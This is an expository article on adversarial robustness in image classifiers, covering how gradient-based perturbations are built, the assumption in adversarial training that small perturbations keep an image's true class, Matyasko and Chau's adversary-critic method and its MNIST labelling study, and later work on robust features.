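# Should adversarial perturbations change the true class? Label-preserving and label-changing views of robustness

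## What does adversarial training assume about the true class?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier resist inputs altered to fool it. It trains the classifier to give each altered input the same label as the original. This makes sense only if the alteration does not change the input's true class. Researchers disagree about whether to build robustness on that assumption, and most of the disagreement concerns images.

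An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this research, contains small colour photographs in ten classes, including cat, horse, ship and truck. The classifier receives each photograph as a list x of 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. It computes a score for every class from x and outputs the class with the highest score.

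Training adjusts the classifier's weights, θ, to reduce a loss function L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the classifier's scores for a training picture x fit its label y. The loss is close to zero when the classifier puts nearly all its confidence on y, and it grows as that confidence falls. Training repeatedly uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ to find small changes to the weights that would lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the picture so that the loss goes up.

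Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a search of this kind. They started with pictures that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it output a different label they had chosen. They found one for every picture on every network they tried, and the changes were hard to see. They made AlexNet, an influential image network of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under noise that made the digits hardly readable, while the tailored changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

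"Intriguing properties of neural networks" used the name adversarial examples for images altered slightly to change a network's prediction. It gives a one-clause reason for treating the new predictions as errors: a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Later it says, more carefully, that imperceptibly tiny perturbations do not normally change the class.

The clause is a claim about the true label, which is the class people would give an input as it now looks. Some papers call this the oracle label. The true label of an unaltered photograph is normally y. Finding the true label of an altered photograph would require showing it to people, which nobody does in ordinary training.

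### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how changes too small to notice can reverse a classifier's answer. The explanation requires only a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. It answers "cat" if the weighted sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative, so a picture that scores 0.2 is classified as "cat". An attacker who can change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by about 0.0031, so all 100 together lower it by about 0.31. The score is now about −0.11, and the classifier answers "dog".

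If the attacker had picked the directions at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out. The score would typically have shifted by about 0.03, and the model would almost always still have classified the picture as a "cat". In general, the worst-case shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change per input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The total effect therefore grows with n even though the limit on each input stays the same. With weights of the same size, the score for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 inputs, could move by more than 9.

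Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction. After one such step, a network that had classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

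The adversarial training objective has no term for what a person would see in the altered picture. Adversarial training assumes separately that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after the perturbation, and this depends on ε being small enough.

### Why researchers chose small bounds

To limit an attacker, researchers bound the size of the perturbation δ, usually measured with a norm. The max norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The inputs within distance ε of x form a norm ball around x, and ε is the perturbation bound.

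The original argument for the max norm was based on measurement precision. Digital images often store 8 bits per value, so they discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to changes below that precision, at least where the classes are well separated. At this scale, the guarantee that the true class stays the same is about as strong as it could be, because the camera or file format would have discarded the difference. The panda perturbation matched the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit encoding.

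But on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they used a larger ε of 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range. They justified this by noting that MNIST pixels mean roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits easily. So there were already two arguments, one from the sensor's precision and one from what people can still read, and only the first comes close to a proof.

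In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images. They used the max-norm ball as a natural candidate and left better notions of similarity to future work. Their bound was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the latter became the usual figure. The storage argument covers a change of only one step on the colour scale, so whether an eight-step change preserves the class depends on human eyesight.

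Mądry and colleagues also knew that a bound can be too large. In response to an earlier group's report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, they pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which neither a classifier nor a person could classify correctly. They also remarked that the perturbations in some of their own MNIST examples, made under a large ℓ2 bound, could confuse a human.

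### Where the old label enters

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed ordinary pictures and fast-gradient-sign pictures in equal parts, and the error rate of an MNIST network on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then wrote the idea as a single objective, which is still the standard one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

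For a given picture x with label y, the inner maximum is the worst loss that any perturbation within the bound can cause. For the outer minimum, training looks for the weights θ that make this worst loss as small as possible on average.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball around x. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and moves every pixel value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If any value has now strayed more than ε from the original, the attack pulls it back to the edge of the ball, which is the "projection". Then it repeats:

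$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that took seven steps of size 2 within the bound of 8. The network correctly classified 87.3% of untouched test pictures and 45.8% of pictures under a 20-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on untouched pictures, so even this early version of adversarial training reduced accuracy on them.

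Adversarial training assumes that the perturbed picture x+δ has the same true class as x, because the loss still uses y, the label of x. PGD moves the picture as far as the ball allows from what the classifier classifies as y, and the weight update then trains the classifier to output y anyway. This is correct if people would still call the picture y, but if they would now call it something else, the classifier is learning a wrong answer even though the loss still falls.

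Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that adversarial training can be seen as requesting labels for new points, with the human labeller replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Copying is a good heuristic when the points are near enough. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (Matyasko and Chau, 2018) lists as a limitation of adversarial training its assumption that adversarial noise is "label non-changing".

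### The same assumption in testing

Like adversarial training, evaluation gives a perturbed input the label of the original. A threat model defines what an attacker may do and what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the usual version, the attacker wants any misclassification, may add any perturbation inside a norm ball, and knows everything about the model (the "white-box" setting). The paper states that this definition assumes small changes do not change the true class.

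The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs to which the model gives the original label under every perturbation within the bound. Real attacks give only an upper bound on this score, since a weak attack misses perturbations that a stronger one would find. Some defences also look more robust than they are because they hide useful gradients from the attack, a problem called gradient masking. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard to address this. It barred several kinds of model that mainly obstruct gradient-based attacks and tested the rest with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, the third looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and the fourth uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed.

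RobustBench limits max-norm perturbations to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Croce and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label "should stay the same". The benchmark doesn't check whether it does. If an attack makes an image of a horse look like a dog and the classifier outputs "dog", the benchmark counts that as an error.

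Recent papers still use this setup. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, describe the norm ball as part of the "established white-box threat model", state the same min-max objective, and test at 8/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, all under a fixed norm bound. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unperturbed images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for plotting robust accuracy over a range of ε instead of at one value. This describes a model better, but every point on the curve is still scored against the original label, and the assumption that this label still applies gets weaker as ε grows.

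### Two questions, four cases

Perturbing an input x by δ can change the model's prediction, the true label, or both. Published definitions of adversarial examples don't clearly separate these changes. Carlini and colleagues note that most papers call x+δ adversarial if the model misclassifies it, while some require only that the model classify it differently from x. The two definitions are equivalent if the model classified x correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the true label.

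| Did the prediction change? | Did the true label change? | What has happened | Standard objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The classifier is still right | Rewards it |
| Yes | No | Sensitivity-based adversarial example | Penalises it |
| No | Yes | Invariance-based adversarial example | Rewards it, although the answer is now wrong |
| Yes | Yes | The classifier is right if it outputs the new class | Penalises it, even when the answer is right |

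The adversarial training objective uses the first column but not the second, so its assessment can be wrong only when the perturbation changes the true label.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) includes a toy problem in which each picture shows one bright line, vertical or horizontal. In the smallest version, the pictures are two pixels by two. Vertical pictures are also brighter overall by 0.05 per pixel, and horizontal ones are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels and uses a cut-off of 2 gets every picture right, because vertical pictures sum to 2.2 and horizontal ones to 1.8. Darkening every pixel of a vertical picture by a little over 0.05 brings the sum below 2, so the classifier labels the picture horizontal even though the line is still vertical. This is a sensitivity-based error. One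 can extend the example to show an invariance-based error. If the line is turned on its side and the background brightness is left alone, the sum is still 2.2, so the classifier still labels the picture vertical, though anyone would call it horizontal. Both errors occur because the classifier uses only the total brightness, not the direction of the line.

Fawzi and colleagues compared it with a more flexible classifier that does capture orientation. The smallest change that reverses this classifier's answer substantially alters the direction of the line, which they took as a sign of robustness. They measured robustness as the average size of the smallest change that switches the prediction, which doesn't depend on true labels.

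How often the cases in the last two rows of the table occur depends on the ball. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) splits the ball around each picture into an oracle-invariant set, where people would still give the original label, and an oracle-sensitive set, where they would not. Standard adversarial training treats the oracle-sensitive set as empty. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that if it is empty, invariance-based examples exist only outside the ball and the two kinds of error remain separate. If it isn't, training against one kind can produce the other. A smaller ε can exclude perturbations that change the class, but *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) observes that a perturbation that keeps the class may have the same norm as one that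 changes it, so a ball small enough to exclude the harmful perturbation also excludes the harmless one.

On the label-preserving view, a robust classifier keeps its prediction when a picture changes but its true class does not. The task is therefore to find a set of perturbations that preserve the class and to train on the original labels. On the label-changing view, only changes that would also fool a person should fool a robust classifier, so its adversarial examples should have a new true label. Matyasko and Chau turned this view into a training method that uses a second network called the adversary critic. Both views count a changed prediction on an unchanged class as an error, but they disagree about what to require of a classifier when the class can change.

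## Should a robust classifier's mistakes look like the class it chose?

Matyasko and Chau write, "Ideally, what confuses neural network should be confusing to humans." A person who mistakes a handwritten 1 for a 7 usually has a reason, such as a stroke across the top. Matyasko and Chau want a classifier's mistakes to have similar reasons, so a perturbation that changes its answer from 1 to 7 should remove what identifies the digit as a 1 and add what identifies a 7.

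Their example comes from a network they trained on MNIST with their own method. An attack made the network classify a 1 as a 7 by adding a top stroke, and a 7 as a 1 by erasing the top stroke. They say one can predict the network's "mistakes" by eye. Their quotation marks are justified, since a person would now call the altered 1 a 7 too.

The stroke also shows why Matyasko and Chau distrust norm balls. Suppose it takes 12 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image from blank to full ink. Its ℓ2 size is √12, or about 3.5. Changing every pixel by about 0.12 gives a perturbation of the same size but leaves only a faint haze over a readable 1. An ℓ2 ball that contains the haze also contains the stroke. The distance to the nearest other class also varies a good deal between images, so a radius that suits one digit will be too small or too large for others. They therefore put no prior limit on the perturbation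 and examine what the image looks like once the classifier has changed its answer.

### How much the argument asks for

Part of the argument is hard to dispute. If a classifier agreed with people about every possible image, it would have no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed its answer would also change the true label.

Passing Matyasko and Chau's test doesn't show that a classifier is robust. An attack finds only some of the perturbations that change the prediction, and the others may not look like the class the classifier chose. It also stops only when the prediction has changed, so it never finds an image changed from a 1 to a 7 that is still classified as a 1. A classifier could make many of these invariance-based errors and still pass.

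Matyasko and Chau also move from a weaker demand to a stronger one. In their opening sentence, they require adversarial examples to confuse people, but in their definition of robustness, they require them to be indistinguishable from real data of the target class. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 meets only the weaker demand. We should expect such scrawls when a good classifier faces an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, because that change goes just over the boundary between the classes. One reviewer of their paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, suggested a still weaker condition, that a misclassified image may look like anything except its original class. That would be enough to rule out sensitivity-based errors. Most of the method's components are there to meet the strongest demand, which in this example means producing a convincing 7.

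### Matching pictures together with their labels

The training objective has two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathcal{D}\big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x,y),\; p_{\text{adv}}(x,y)\,\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures. In the second, 𝒟 is a distance between two probability distributions, and λ is its weight. The distribution p_data describes real pictures paired with their labels. Each sample from p_adv pairs an altered picture with a target label. The picture starts as a real one from a different class, and an attack alters it until the classifier outputs the target.

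Training has to match pictures together with their labels, because matching pictures alone would not correct even a very fragile network. Suppose an invisible change can push a network's answer from "1" to "7". Without labels, the altered pictures look like ordinary digits, so the distance between p_data(x) and p_adv(x) is almost zero and training has nothing to correct. With labels, each altered picture is a plain 1 labeled 7, a pair that real data almost never contain, so the distance is large.

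Training can reduce this distance only by changing the weights θ, which determine the gradients the attack follows and therefore the pictures it produces. The second term favours weights under which the attack can reach "7" only by making the picture resemble a 7. The objective never gives an altered picture its old label, so it avoids adversarial training's assumption that the picture still belongs to its original class.

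### The critic

Nobody can compute the distance 𝒟 directly for images, so Matyasko and Chau estimate it with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. Here the attack on the classifier takes the generator's place, and the discriminator is the adversary critic.

The critic has one output per class, so ten for MNIST. Output D₇ estimates the probability that a picture is a real 7 and not some other digit that the attack has pushed into that class. Writing A(x, k) for the result of attacking picture x with target class k, the loss for output k is

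$$\min_{D_k}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,:\,y=k}\big[\log D_k(x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\,:\,y\neq k}\big[\log\big(1-D_k(A(x,k))\big)\big]$$

and the classifier minimises

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{x\,:\,y\neq k}\big[\log D_k(A(x,k))\big]$$

If the critic assigns an altered 1 a 2% probability of being a real 7, the classifier's penalty is −log 0.02, or about 3.9. At 80%, the penalty is about 0.2. (The paper prints these logarithms without the minus signs that such losses normally carry.) Training alternates between the two networks, so the critic keeps learning to detect the altered pictures that the latest classifier misclassifies.

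For the penalty to change the weights usefully, its gradient has to pass from the critic to the perturbed picture, then back through each step of the attack to θ. Ordinary adversarial training treats the perturbed picture as fixed once the attack has finished. Matyasko and Chau consider this its second fault, after the assumption about labels, because a network trained that way may fit the current attack without accounting for how the attack will change when the weights do. Their remedy takes a lot of computation. The attack already uses gradients with respect to the pixels, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives.

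A third term, which they call adversarial cycle-consistency, runs the attack twice. It pushes a picture x from its own class s to a target t, pushes the result back to s, and penalises the distance from the starting point:

$$\big\lVert A\big(A(x,t),\,s\big) - x \big\rVert_2$$

If perturbing a 1 towards "7" adds a top stroke, perturbing it back should remove the stroke and little else. Matyasko and Chau say the term stabilises training and improves robustness, but their results include no version trained without it. The reviewer who suggested the weaker condition couldn't see what the term was for.

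The critic is discarded after training, so the final classifier takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one, unlike defences that keep a detector to screen incoming pictures.

### The attack, with one step worked out

This scheme would not work if the attack stopped at the first wrong answer. With ten classes, the attack may stop when the target class has little more than a tenth of the probability, and the image will still show much of the original digit. The reviewer pointed out that if the critic judged only such images, forcing them to resemble typical 7s would give the classifier a fractured boundary. The aim is for the attack to reach the interior of the class.

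So the attack aims for confidence. It looks for the smallest perturbation r that raises the target class's probability p to at least C. During training C is the classifier's average confidence on real pictures, which the method tracks separately for each class, so that altered 7s should get about the confidence that real 7s get. To find r, the attack treats log p as a straight line near the current picture, with gradient w. The shortest move that reaches log C on that line is

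$$r \;=\; \frac{\log C - \log p}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\; w$$

Since log p isn't a straight line, the attack recomputes p and w and repeats. It uses log p instead of p because the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, flattens near 0 and 1 and leaves hardly any gradient to follow.

Consider a toy classifier with two inputs, whose log-odds for the target class are 3 times the first input plus 4 times the second, plus a constant. In this example, p is now 5% and C is 95%.

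- The gap to close is log 0.95 − log 0.05 = 2.94.
- For this classifier the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the weights, so w = 0.95 × (3, 4) = (2.85, 3.80), and ‖w‖² = 22.6.
- The step is r = (2.94 / 22.6) × (2.85, 3.80) = (0.37, 0.50), which has length 0.62.
- The log-odds go up by 3 × 0.37 + 4 × 0.50, or about 3.1, from −2.94 to roughly 0.16. That makes p about 54%.

The step falls well short of 95% because the gradient of log p shrinks as p grows. Four more steps, of length about 0.25, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.03, raise p to 80%, 90%, 94% and 94.9%. That makes five steps, the same number Matyasko and Chau allow the attack during training.

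The basic iterative method, an older attack of the PGD family, takes steps of a fixed size instead. It overshoots if the steps are too large and needs many of them if they are too small, which takes a lot of computation when every step has to be differentiated. Another reviewer objected that an adaptive step hardly makes a new attack, and pointed out that the rule "stop when p reaches C" is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, and that ignoring this would bias the training. The published version replaces the missing gradient with that of a smooth curve, and reports that the estimate is biased but works well in practice.

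The target class can be chosen at random, but the classifier ended up more robust when the attack targeted the class with the nearest boundary. All the reported experiments use that rule.

### Results on handwritten digits

Matyasko and Chau ran all their experiments on MNIST, using both a network with three fully connected layers of 1,200 units and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They compared the critic with ordinary training and three other defences. The first is fast-gradient-sign adversarial training with ε = 0.1. The second, virtual adversarial training, penalises any change in the network's output probabilities under a small perturbation and needs no labels. The third, margin maximisation, which Matyasko and Chau had published a year earlier, pushes the decision boundary away from the training pictures.

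They measured robustness as the ℓ2 size of the perturbation that an attack needs, divided by the ℓ2 size of the picture and averaged over the test set. They used three attacks: DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary; the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that causes an error; and their own attack, which continues until the classifier is as confident in the wrong class as it had been in the right one. The last two columns of the table give the results when people labelled the pictures that this third attack produced.

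| Network and training | Clean error | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | High-confidence attack | People gave target label | People gave original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | 1.46% | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.173 | 0.6% | 98.7% |
| Fully connected, adversarial | 0.90% | 0.228 | 0.210 | 0.299 | 19.0% | 77.2% |
| Fully connected, virtual adversarial | 0.84% | 0.244 | 0.215 | 0.355 | 35.1% | 59.7% |
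| Fully connected, margin | 0.84% | 0.262 | 0.230 | 0.453 | 60.5% | 34.5% |
| Fully connected, critic | 1.18% | 0.290 | 0.272 | 0.575 | 88.0% | 9.9% |
| LeNet-5, ordinary | 0.64% | 0.157 | 0.148 | 0.207 | 2.5% | 96.5% |
| LeNet-5, adversarial | 0.55% | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.286 | 19.1% | 75.9% |
| LeNet-5, virtual adversarial | 0.60% | 0.225 | 0.195 | 0.330 | 26.8% | 67.7% |
| LeNet-5, margin | 0.54% | 0.248 | 0.225 | 0.470 | 81.8% | 13.2% |
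| LeNet-5, critic | 0.93% | 0.288 | 0.278 | 0.590 | 92.3% | 6.5% |

All three attacks needed the largest perturbations against the critic-trained networks, but the margin varied. DeepFool needed perturbations 27% larger against the fully connected network with a critic than against the adversarially trained one. For the high-confidence attack, which was used to train the network with a critic, the difference was 92%.

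They also made more mistakes on unaltered digits than any of the other defended networks. The LeNet-5 with a critic got 93 of the 10,000 test digits wrong on average, against 55 with adversarial training and 64 with no defence. These numbers are small, but the critic increased clean error on MNIST, while the other three defences reduced it on both networks.

### What people saw

The labelling study bears most directly on the paper's thesis. Matyasko and Chau recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They altered the 10,000 test pictures with their high-confidence attack, aimed at the nearest class, and split them into 400 assignments of 25 pictures. A different worker labelled each assignment.

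People saw the digit that the classifier had named in about 88% and 92% of the pictures that had supposedly fooled the critic-trained networks. The figure was about 19% for adversarially trained networks, and 0.6% and 2.5% for undefended ones. When an attack beat an undefended network, people nearly always still saw the original digit.

A reviewer complained that the submitted paper gave no statistics for this study, and the published version adds no error bars. This hardly matters for the main comparison, between 19% and 88%. If each network had its own 400 workers, the standard error is about two percentage points even if each worker's 25 answers count as only one, so chance can't explain the difference. A bigger limitation is that only one person labelled each picture, so we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed about the same one.

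The study doesn't establish why the percentages differ. One possible reason is the size of the perturbations, since larger changes alter digits more often. The attack kept changing each picture until the network was confident, which takes larger changes when the network is more robust. The perturbations were 58% and 59% as large as the pictures themselves for the critic-trained networks, compared with 30% and 29% for the adversarially trained ones.

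Perturbation size may explain much of this effect. Across the ten networks, ordered by perturbation size under the high-confidence attack, the share of changed labels rises at every step except one, where it stays at 19%. Knowing the training method adds little to that prediction. The direction of the perturbation also matters. A random change of the same size would leave a messy 1 rather than a 7, so the gradients must point somewhere meaningful. Architecture evidently matters too, because the two margin-trained networks needed perturbations of nearly the same size, 0.453 and 0.470, yet people gave the target label to 60% of the pictures in one case and 82% in the other. But nothing in the table suggests that the critic produces better-looking 7s than another method would at the same size. Testing that would require stopping every attack at the same distance and then asking people to label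 the pictures, which Matyasko and Chau didn't do.

They could reply that the changes are meant to be large, because they set out to build a network that keeps its answer until somebody has redrawn the digit, and redrawing a digit takes a large change. This is a fair defence of the result but a weaker one of the method, because margin maximisation reached 82% with LeNet-5, with no critic, no target-class data to imitate and a lower clean error. The margin-maximisation paper describes the method as equivalent to robust optimisation, the label-preserving family that includes adversarial training. A label-preserving method can thus produce mostly label-changing mistakes, and ordinary adversarial training can also yield perturbations with recognisable features of the target class. One can accept the claim about what a robust classifier's mistakes should look like without training on it directly.

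### How far to trust the robustness figures

The claim that the critic beats adversarial training rests on a comparison with a weak baseline. Matyasko and Chau compared their method with one-step adversarial training at ε = 0.1 on MNIST, although they cite Mądry and colleagues, who had already published multi-step training at ε = 0.3. The one-step baseline trains against max-norm perturbations, but all the tests measure perturbations in ℓ2. Matyasko and Chau also report no robust accuracy at a fixed bound, so their critic-trained networks can't be compared with the models on standard leaderboards. An average perturbation size can be large even when tiny changes still flip the classification of a minority of images.

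Later work by Matyasko and Chau gives another reason for caution. *PDPGD* (2021) introduced an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network, adjusting during the search how heavily it penalises size relative to failure. It found the smallest perturbations in 35 of 36 comparisons, and for some robust MNIST models the older attacks' estimates had been far too large. For a network adversarially trained in the max norm, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 5.03 with DeepFool, 2.08 with Carlini–Wagner and 1.06 with the new attack, which needed almost as much, 0.98, for an undefended network. For a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, the three averages were 3.08, 2.34 and 2.18, in the same order.

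The 2018 results rely on two outside attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, and the 2018 paper ran Carlini–Wagner for a tenth as many iterations as the 2021 paper did. The 2018 perturbation sizes are therefore upper limits, and some may be loose. It's hard to guess which networks' sizes would shrink most under a stronger attack. The weak attacks may also have made the adversarially trained baseline look more robust than it was, and *PDPGD* tested only undefended and adversarially trained models, so it doesn't show how the critic-trained ones would fare. The 2021 figures suggest that adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm would have been a much stronger baseline than training in the max norm.

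Gradient masking is another concern. The classifier's loss depends on where five gradient steps lead, so training can reduce it either by moving the boundary to a sensible place or by distorting the gradients so that the steps go in the wrong direction. Three different attacks agree on the ranking, which is mildly reassuring, but all three follow gradients. The usual check is to run an adaptive attack, designed for the defence being tested, and an attack that needs no gradients. There seems to be no published adaptive attack on the critic-trained networks and no independent replication, although Matyasko and Chau released their code.

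### What became of the idea

The 2018 paper ends with plans to scale the method to harder datasets and try it on audio and text. Matyasko's doctoral thesis, *Towards deep neural networks robust to adversarial examples* (2020), argues again for the critic. Its abstract lists theoretical guarantees, formal verification and attacks that aren't restricted by a norm as future work. *PDPGD* returns to the standard definition of a successful attack and doesn't mention the critic. Its plan for future work is to combine the new attack with adversarial training.

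Scaling up was bound to be hard because the attack has to generate images using only the classifier's gradients. One stroke can turn a 1 into a 7, but turning a photograph of a ship into a convincing photograph of a horse means repainting most of the picture, and training would require differentiating the loss through every step of the attack.

A similar idea appears in research on explaining classifiers' decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a model to decide differently, for instance how much less debt a rejected loan applicant would need. The explanation is useless if it describes an applicant who could not exist, so researchers in this field also want altered inputs to look like real members of the target class. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, build this requirement into training. For a sample of inputs,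 they pick a random target class and alter the inputs by following the gradient until the model assigns that class a high enough probability. One term of the loss then raises the model's score for real members of the target class and lowers it for the altered inputs, until the two get similar scores.

In 2018 a reviewer asked Matyasko and Chau whether the critic and the classifier could be the same network. In counterfactual training they are, because the classifier's own score separates the real examples from the altered ones.

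Each search for the target class also passes through inputs that differ only slightly from the original. Altmeyer and colleagues take the last one whose largest change is still below ε and train the model to give it the original label, as in adversarial training. A single loss therefore trains the model to keep the original label under small changes and to make the search's final inputs look like the target class. The method still needs an ε above which it stops assigning the original label, and Matyasko and Chau hoped to do without that number.

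The results on images are modest so far. On MNIST, the average distance between the altered digits and real digits of the target class was about 6% lower than with ordinary training. A second measure, which compares the two sets of pictures as distributions, got worse by 70%, but the standard error was 218 percentage points, so this result is uninformative. The paper's sample pictures show recognisable digits where the ordinary network's altered inputs don't, but nobody asked people to label them. When the attack had to leave the top and bottom five rows of pixels unchanged, it needed changes 35% larger than for the ordinary network. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary network's vulnerability to small adversarial changes that don't resemble the target class.

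## Why do adversarially trained classifiers produce recognisable perturbations?

Adversarial training only teaches a classifier to keep its answer when a picture changes slightly. It does not specify what a successful attack should look like. Yet when an attacker makes much larger changes to fool such a classifier, the result often resembles another class. Matyasko and Chau's labelling study already showed a little of this, since people saw the target class far more often when the fooled network was adversarially trained than when it was undefended.

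### How researchers found the effect

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like static for ordinary networks, but followed the edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with an ε far larger than in training. This produced noisy versions of the original pictures when run against ordinary networks, but pictures that could often pass for another class when run against robust ones. They judged the results by eye and called the experiments exploratory. They also credited an earlier paper by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who had trained networks with a penalty on the input gradient and found that targeted attacks on digits produced images resembling the target.

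Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate pictures, fill in missing regions, turn one kind of object into another and sharpen low-resolution images without a generator network. They took one adversarially trained classifier per dataset and changed the pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. More recently, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) used the same idea, training a classifier against PGD so that its gradients can steer an image generator towards a class.

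Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, provide evidence that perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks can look meaningful without following the outlines of the picture under attack. They studied universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that has to fool the network on many different inputs, so it can't depend on the content of any one of them. They trained networks, including some that label every pixel of a street scene, on perturbations shared by small groups of pictures. The universal patterns that still fooled these networks were clearly visible and showed parts of the target scene, which must have come from what the network had learned about the target.

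### Features that people can't see

Tsipras and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes the classifier insensitive to the training perturbations, which are small enough that people ignore them. Any perturbation that still changes the classifier's output should therefore be closer to one that would change a person's answer.

This explains why the perturbations no longer look like static, but not why they show features of the target class. A classifier could ignore every small change and still respond to large changes that mean nothing to people, such as a big shift in background brightness.

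Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, filled in more of the story. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is a robust feature if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set:

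$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if a small adversarial perturbation can stop it from predicting the label. Ordinary training rewards any predictive feature, so the network uses both robust and non-robust ones. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features, so an attacker has to change the robust ones, which people can usually see.

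In their best-known experiment, Ilyas et al. (2019) tested whether non-robust features predict anything. They gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a random target class, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network output that class, and relabelled it as the target. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "ship", for example. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each original class always received the same wrong target, so the visible features consistently indicated the wrong class. The network still reached 43.7%. The invisible perturbations must therefore have contained information about the target class that also applies to real photographs.

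### A worked case with two Gaussians

Ilyas and colleagues also built a model simple enough to solve. Pictures of the two classes are points scattered around the means μ and −μ with covariance Σ. The best classifier outputs the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. Training against an ℓ2 attacker leaves μ as it was but replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

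where λ gets smaller as the attacker's bound grows.

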